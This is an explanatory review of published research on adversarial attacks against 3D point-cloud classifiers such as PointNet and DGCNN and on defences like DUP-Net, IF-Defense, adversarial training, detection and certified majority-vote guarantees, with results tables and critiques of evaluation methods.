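Wu and colleagues also tried building a mesh from the predicted surface and sampling new points from it. The mesh could lose thin parts, and PointNet classified one chair that had lost its legs this way as a monitor. Moving the existing points instead kept the legs, because the shape network gives almost no gradient in a region it has missed, so points there stay in place.

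### Why a defence against shifting may not help against dropping

Wu and colleagues tested the same defences against C&W shifting and against dropping 200 points. Each cell gives accuracy after shifting, then after dropping.

| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% / 40.2% | 0.0% / 69.0% | 0.0% / 55.1% |
| Random sampling | 77.5% / 39.5% | 73.1% / 39.6% | 50.2% / 23.8% |
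| Outlier removal | 82.8% / 42.6% | 77.7% / 69.2% | 76.5% / 59.4% |
| DUP-Net | 84.6% / 46.9% | 80.6% / 72.0% | 42.7% / 36.0% |
| Adversarial training | 25.4% / 49.0% | 20.0% / 67.1% | 11.9% / 55.4% |
| IF-Defense | 86.3% / 64.6% | 87.0% / 79.1% | 85.5% / 73.2% |

Outlier removal gained 83 percentage points on PointNet against shifting but only two against dropping. Random sampling made dropping much more damaging to PointNet++ and DGCNN, because the sampling deleted more points from clouds that had already lost important ones.

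Zhou and colleagues found the same conflict in DUP-Net. After an attack dropped 200 points, PointNet had 39.1% accuracy without a defence and 48.1% with upsampling alone. Adding outlier removal before the upsampling lowered accuracy to 43.7%. Upsampling places new points near existing ones, so it can thicken a sparse surface but can't rebuild a missing lamp base.

IF-Defense does better because its shape network has learned what whole objects look like. Wu and colleagues show it extending the front of an airplane after an attack had removed the nose. But with this defence, PointNet was still 23 percentage points less accurate on attacked clouds than on clean ones. A shifted point often stays close to its original position, but when a point is dropped, the defence has to guess what was there.

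The table's comparison is unfair to adversarial training. Wu and colleagues computed the attacks against it on the adversarially trained network itself, but the attackers facing the other defences didn't know the defence would alter the cloud before classification.

### What happens when the attacker knows about the defence

Zhou and colleagues argued that DUP-Net would be hard to attack directly because its outlier removal either keeps or deletes each point, which gives no useful gradient. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) found a simple way round this in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*. At each step, their attack computes which points outlier removal would keep and treats that choice as fixed. It then sends the gradient back through PointNet and the upsampling network to those points, moves them, and applies outlier removal again.

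| Attack | DUP-Net's accuracy | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| C&W, built on PointNet alone | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| C&W, built on PointNet and the upsampler | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| C&W, built on the whole defence | 0.0% | 1.62 |
| PGD, limit of 0.01 per coordinate | 5.4% | – |
| PGD, limit of 0.05 per coordinate | 0.8% | – |

The defence-aware C&W attack still succeeded every time against DUP-Net, but it had to move the points about twice as far.

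DUP-Net does even worse against PGD. With a limit of 0.01 on each coordinate, a point can move at most 0.017, less than a third of the typical gap between neighbours, so the attack creates almost no outliers. Under this attack, PointNet's accuracy was 5.4% with DUP-Net and 7.1% without it. DUP-Net scored well against ordinary C&W because that attack leaves stray points for it to remove.

Sun and colleagues also broke GvG-PointNet++, a version of PointNet++ designed to ignore damaged parts of a cloud. The network predicts the object's centre from each local group of points and discards groups whose predictions are too far off. An attack on the classification loss alone can lose its gradient when the network discards a group, so Sun and colleagues included the centre predictions in the attack. They either kept the predictions accurate so that the network would keep damaged groups, or made so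 many inaccurate that too few groups remained.

With a limit of 0.05 per coordinate, the original attack left 5.4% accuracy, and disrupting the centre predictions reduced this to zero. The paper's headline success rate of 100% applies only at some budgets. At a limit of 0.01, the best attack left 17.9% accuracy, and none of the L2 attacks reduced accuracy to zero.

Wu and colleagues designed a defence-aware attack on their own method, IF-Defense, that distorts the surface predicted by its shape network. Under this attack, the defended classifiers' accuracy was 65.9% for PointNet, 63.8% for PointNet++ and 61.8% for DGCNN. These results are encouraging, but they are upper limits on the defence's robustness. The attack targets the shape network and doesn't backpropagate the classifier's loss through all 200 restoration steps, so a more direct attack might lower accuracy further.

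### Adversarial training and the pooling layer

Adversarial training adds attacked clouds to the training data. In its standard form, it looks for network weights that minimise

average over clouds of ( max over allowed movements δ of L(X + δ) )

The inner maximum is the strongest attack within a budget. Finding it exactly is impractical, so the trainer approximates it with a short gradient attack on each cloud, then updates the weights. This makes training several times slower but adds no step at classification time.

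How well adversarial training works depends heavily on which attack the trainer uses. Liu and colleagues trained on single-step attacks that normalise the gradient over the whole cloud. In their table above, this cut the error rate under the same attack from 39.8% to 7.3%, but the error rate under the ten-step per-point attack fell only from 64.5% to 59.1%.

Sun and colleagues used a stronger version, with seven PGD steps and a limit of 0.05 per coordinate. They tested the trained networks against a 200-step attack with the same limit, which had reduced an ordinary PointNet's accuracy to 1.3%. They also replaced PointNet's max pooling with other operations.

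| Pooling in PointNet | Accuracy on clean clouds | Accuracy under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Best of three attention-based operations | 73.9% | 25.4% |
| SoftPool | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Max pooling sends each feature's gradient back to a single point, so the other 1,023 points contribute nothing to learning that feature. Sum pooling gives every point a gradient but weights all values equally, which lowers accuracy on clean point clouds.

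Median pooling did worst, although it was the best choice against Tan and Kotthaus's one-point attack. The median can still change when many points move slightly. Sun and colleagues found that gradient attacks also need many more steps to raise the loss of a network with median pooling. The seven-step attacks used in training were therefore weak, and the 200-step attacks used in testing exposed errors that they had not.

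SoftPool and DeepSym sort the values of each feature before combining them. DeepSym, which Sun and colleagues introduced, passes the sorted list through a small five-layer network. In the toy network, the sorted values of feature 3 are 3, 0.5, 0 and 0. Max pooling gives the first value a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. With weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 instead, moving C down by 1 would lower the pooled value by 0.6, and D would also receive a gradient.

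With 20 attack steps in training, DeepSym reached 47.0% accuracy under the same test, compared with 18.5% for max pooling. This is good evidence that pooling limits what adversarial training can achieve. But the network with DeepSym still misclassified more than half the clouds, even though no coordinate moved by more than 0.05.

Sun and colleagues checked whether misleading gradients explained the improvement by running three attacks that don't use gradients. DeepSym kept 72% to 73% accuracy under these attacks, so they were much weaker than PGD. That suggests the gradients were useful to an attacker, although the three attacks were limited to 2,000 queries per cloud, which is few for a search over 3,072 coordinates.

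### Detecting attacks from unstable outputs

A defender can also refuse to classify a suspicious cloud. Zhang and colleagues observed that PointNet's output changes more under small disturbances when the cloud is adversarial. Their detector makes many disturbed copies of the input by adding noise, rounding coordinates or sampling points at random. It classifies every copy, measures how much each class's probability varies, and averages the variances:

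instability = average over classes of ( variance of the class's probability across the copies )

The detector rejects a cloud if its instability exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, it catches more attacks but rejects more clean clouds. The table shows detection rates when the detector wrongly rejects 5% or 10% of the clean clouds that PointNet classifies correctly.

| Attack | Disturbance | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
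|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting, Chamfer budget of 0.02 | Rounding | 61.3% | 80.8% |
| Dropping 20 points | Noise | 65.7% | 88.7% |
| Dropping 40 points | Noise | 54.3% | 77.6% |
| Adding 32 points | Random sampling | 93.2% | 95.2% |

Zhang and colleagues chose the best disturbance for each attack, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack in advance. Detection also got worse as more points were dropped. Once the critical points for the true class are gone, PointNet can keep predicting the same wrong class.

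Zhang and colleagues' defence-aware attack averages the gradient over 100 disturbed copies, so that the altered cloud should still fool PointNet after a disturbance. With a Chamfer budget of 0.05, the plain attack reduced accuracy to 9.25%. Under the defence-aware attack, accuracy was 64.2% with rounding, 66.1% with noise and 87.8% with random sampling. In most cases, the detector also distinguished the defence-aware attack's clouds from clean ones more easily than it did the plain attack's. Zhang and colleagues took these results as evidence that their defence is robust.

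The result is better evidence about the attack than about the defence. An attacker who knows about the detector can still use the plain attack, so knowing about it can't leave them worse off. If the informed attack does worse than the plain one, it hasn't found the best altered clouds, and its failure doesn't show that no altered cloud can get past the defence.

The attack may have failed because each random sample has different critical points, so the gradients from the copies may point in different directions and partly cancel. Another possible reason is that the attack never tries to reduce the variance that the detector measures. A stronger test would start from clouds that the plain attack had already altered, and lower the true class's probability and this variance together.

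The detection scores also call for caution. With random sampling, accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, or about 35 of the 2,468 test clouds, so there were very few successful attacks to detect. Six of the scores for the defence-aware attacks also appear unchanged, to four decimal places, under all three kinds of disturbance. This is very unlikely to be chance and may be a copying error.

### Combining defences: the 2023 benchmark

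Ji and colleagues combined outlier removal, the shape restoration from IF-Defense and a form of adversarial training they call hybrid training. Hybrid training divides each class's objects among three attacks: adding 200 points, dropping 300 points and shifting points by up to 0.20 per coordinate. The combination averaged 83.45% accuracy over eight networks and eleven attacks. Hybrid training alone averaged 79.35%, IF-Defense 78.4% and outlier removal 75.19%.

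| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.3% → 76.7% | 15.6% → 71.6% | 19.0% → 72.9% |
| SI-Adv | 31.4% → 76.3% | 16.8% → 78.6% | 51.0% → 81.8% |
| Dropping 200 points | 59.6% → 80.8% | 71.5% → 83.1% | 73.1% → 82.9% |
| C&W shifting | 85.6% → 86.4% | 88.2% → 88.7% | 88.7% → 87.3% |
| Average of all eleven | 58.2% → 82.4% | 59.4% → 83.6% | 67.9% → 83.7% |

The arrows run from no defence to the combined defence. The combined defence helped against both shifting and dropping points, while none of the simpler preprocessing methods consistently helped against both. Much of the improvement against dropping probably comes from training on clouds with dropped points.

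Ji and colleagues built every attack on a substitute PointNet and transferred it to the target networks, and the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The undefended networks averaged 67.06%, so the combined defence added about 16 percentage points to reach 83.45%. That figure is a fair estimate for an attacker with little information, but it can't be compared with Sun and colleagues' 33.6% or 47.0%, which come from attackers with full access to the trained network.

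Hybrid training also had an advantage because it trained on larger versions of three of the test attacks. Its score is also uncertain. For SI-Adv on PointNet, one of the paper's tables lists 76.3% and another lists 53.1%.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

3D-ANC, a 2025 defence by Huang and colleagues, is designed to keep classes further apart inside the network. It replaces the last layer with one direction per class, with the same angle between every pair. This angle is the largest possible, about 91.5 degrees for 40 classes. Training pulls each object's features towards the direction for its class and pushes them away from the most similar wrong class. The set of directions can rotate as a whole during training, which helps when some classes have far more examples than others.

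| Attack on ModelNet40 | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient | 1.6% → 80.2% | 0.0% → 84.3% |
| C&W shifting | 64.4% → 79.8% | 34.6% → 84.2% |
| C&W adding points | 48.7% → 75.6% | 27.4% → 69.9% |
| Dropping 200 points | 65.0% → 80.4% | 69.6% → 84.6% |
| AdvPC | 17.6% → 77.9% | 4.3% → 81.3% |
| Average | 39.5% → 78.8% | 27.2% → 80.9% |

Attacks that preserve the shape did more damage. PointNet with 3D-ANC had 53.0% accuracy under SI-Adv and 55.3% under GeoA3. An attacker would choose one of these, so these lower figures are a better measure of the defence than the averages.

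The new layer is part of the network, so an attack that uses the defended network's gradients already passes through it. But the attacks may have been too weak. C&W shifting left even the undefended PointNet with 64.4% accuracy, although it normally fools that network every time. Most of 3D-ANC's improvement came from replacing the last layer alone, which raised accuracy under a gradient attack from 1.6% to nearly 80%. Such a small change may have made the gradients less useful to the attacker without making the network much harder to fool. Testing several attack losses, more steps and attacks without gradients would help to settle this.

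Gu and colleagues defended a point-cloud model that learns from paired images and text. They left the model's main weights unchanged and trained a few extra inputs, called prompts. Three other models guide this training: an image model that takes depth pictures of the object, a text model, and a stronger point-cloud model. An attack on 3D points often loses its effect in a flat picture, so the image model gives fairly stable guidance. After training, the method keeps the prompts and drops the three guiding models, so classification takes no longer.

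| Attack on ModelNet40 | No defence, white-box | Prompts, white-box | Prompts, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| PGD | 63.8% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| C&W shifting | 0.0% | 80.8% | 77.8% |
| Dropping 200 points | 53.0% | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| AOF | 0.0% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| AdvPC | 0.0% | 40.0% | 26.4% |
| Average of eight attacks | 21.1% | 72.6% | 65.7% |

Some of the gain comes from better classification in general, since the prompts also raised the score on clean clouds by almost 20 percentage points. More worryingly, transferred attacks did more damage on average than white-box ones. An attacker with full access could always submit the transferred cloud, so a strong white-box attack should do at least as well. The white-box figures therefore overstate the model's robustness, most clearly for AOF and AdvPC.

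*PWAVEP* (2026) defends by using wavelets to filter fine jitter out of the cloud before classification. An attacker who knows about the filter could rely more on smooth movements of whole regions, as AOF and CageAttack already do.

Jung and colleagues' APC makes a further change to the points to try to cancel the attacker's. As with DUP-Net, a defence-aware test has to give the attacker access to this step and let the attack optimise through it. Alonso and colleagues' manifold regularisation changes the training instead, tying the network's features more closely to the geometry of the object's surface. It doesn't clean the cloud at classification time, so an ordinary white-box attack with strong settings already tests the whole defence.

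### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer, including attacks not yet invented. PointGuard (2021) is the best-known example for point clouds. Gu and colleagues describe it as classifying random subsets of the points and taking a majority vote.

The guarantee follows from counting. Suppose an attacker changes r of a cloud's n points and each subset contains k points. A subset that contains none of the changed points gives the same vote as before. The share of subsets that contain at least one is about

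p = 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ

In the worst case, all of those votes move from the winning class to the runner-up. The answer still won't change if the winner's original share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2p. Similar reasoning covers added and dropped points.

For example, suppose a cloud has 1,024 points, and the right class gets 90% of the subset votes while the runner-up gets 5%. The answer is safe as long as p, the chance that a random subset contains a changed point, is below 42.5%. The guarantee then covers up to 34 changed points with 16 points per subset, but only four with 128. Smaller subsets give a stronger guarantee for the same votes, but they also show the classifier less of the object, which makes a 90% vote harder to get. The guarantee varies from cloud to cloud, and some clouds get none. It also holds only with high probability, because the defender has to estimate the vote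 shares from a sample of subsets.

The guarantee holds however far a point moves, so either subset size in this example would protect against Tan and Kotthaus's one-point attack. Kim and colleagues' attack, which moved 36 points on average, would often fall just outside the larger guarantee, and dropping 200 points would fall far outside it. A guarantee based on the number of changed points also gives no protection against attacks such as PGD that move nearly every point, even if each moves only slightly.
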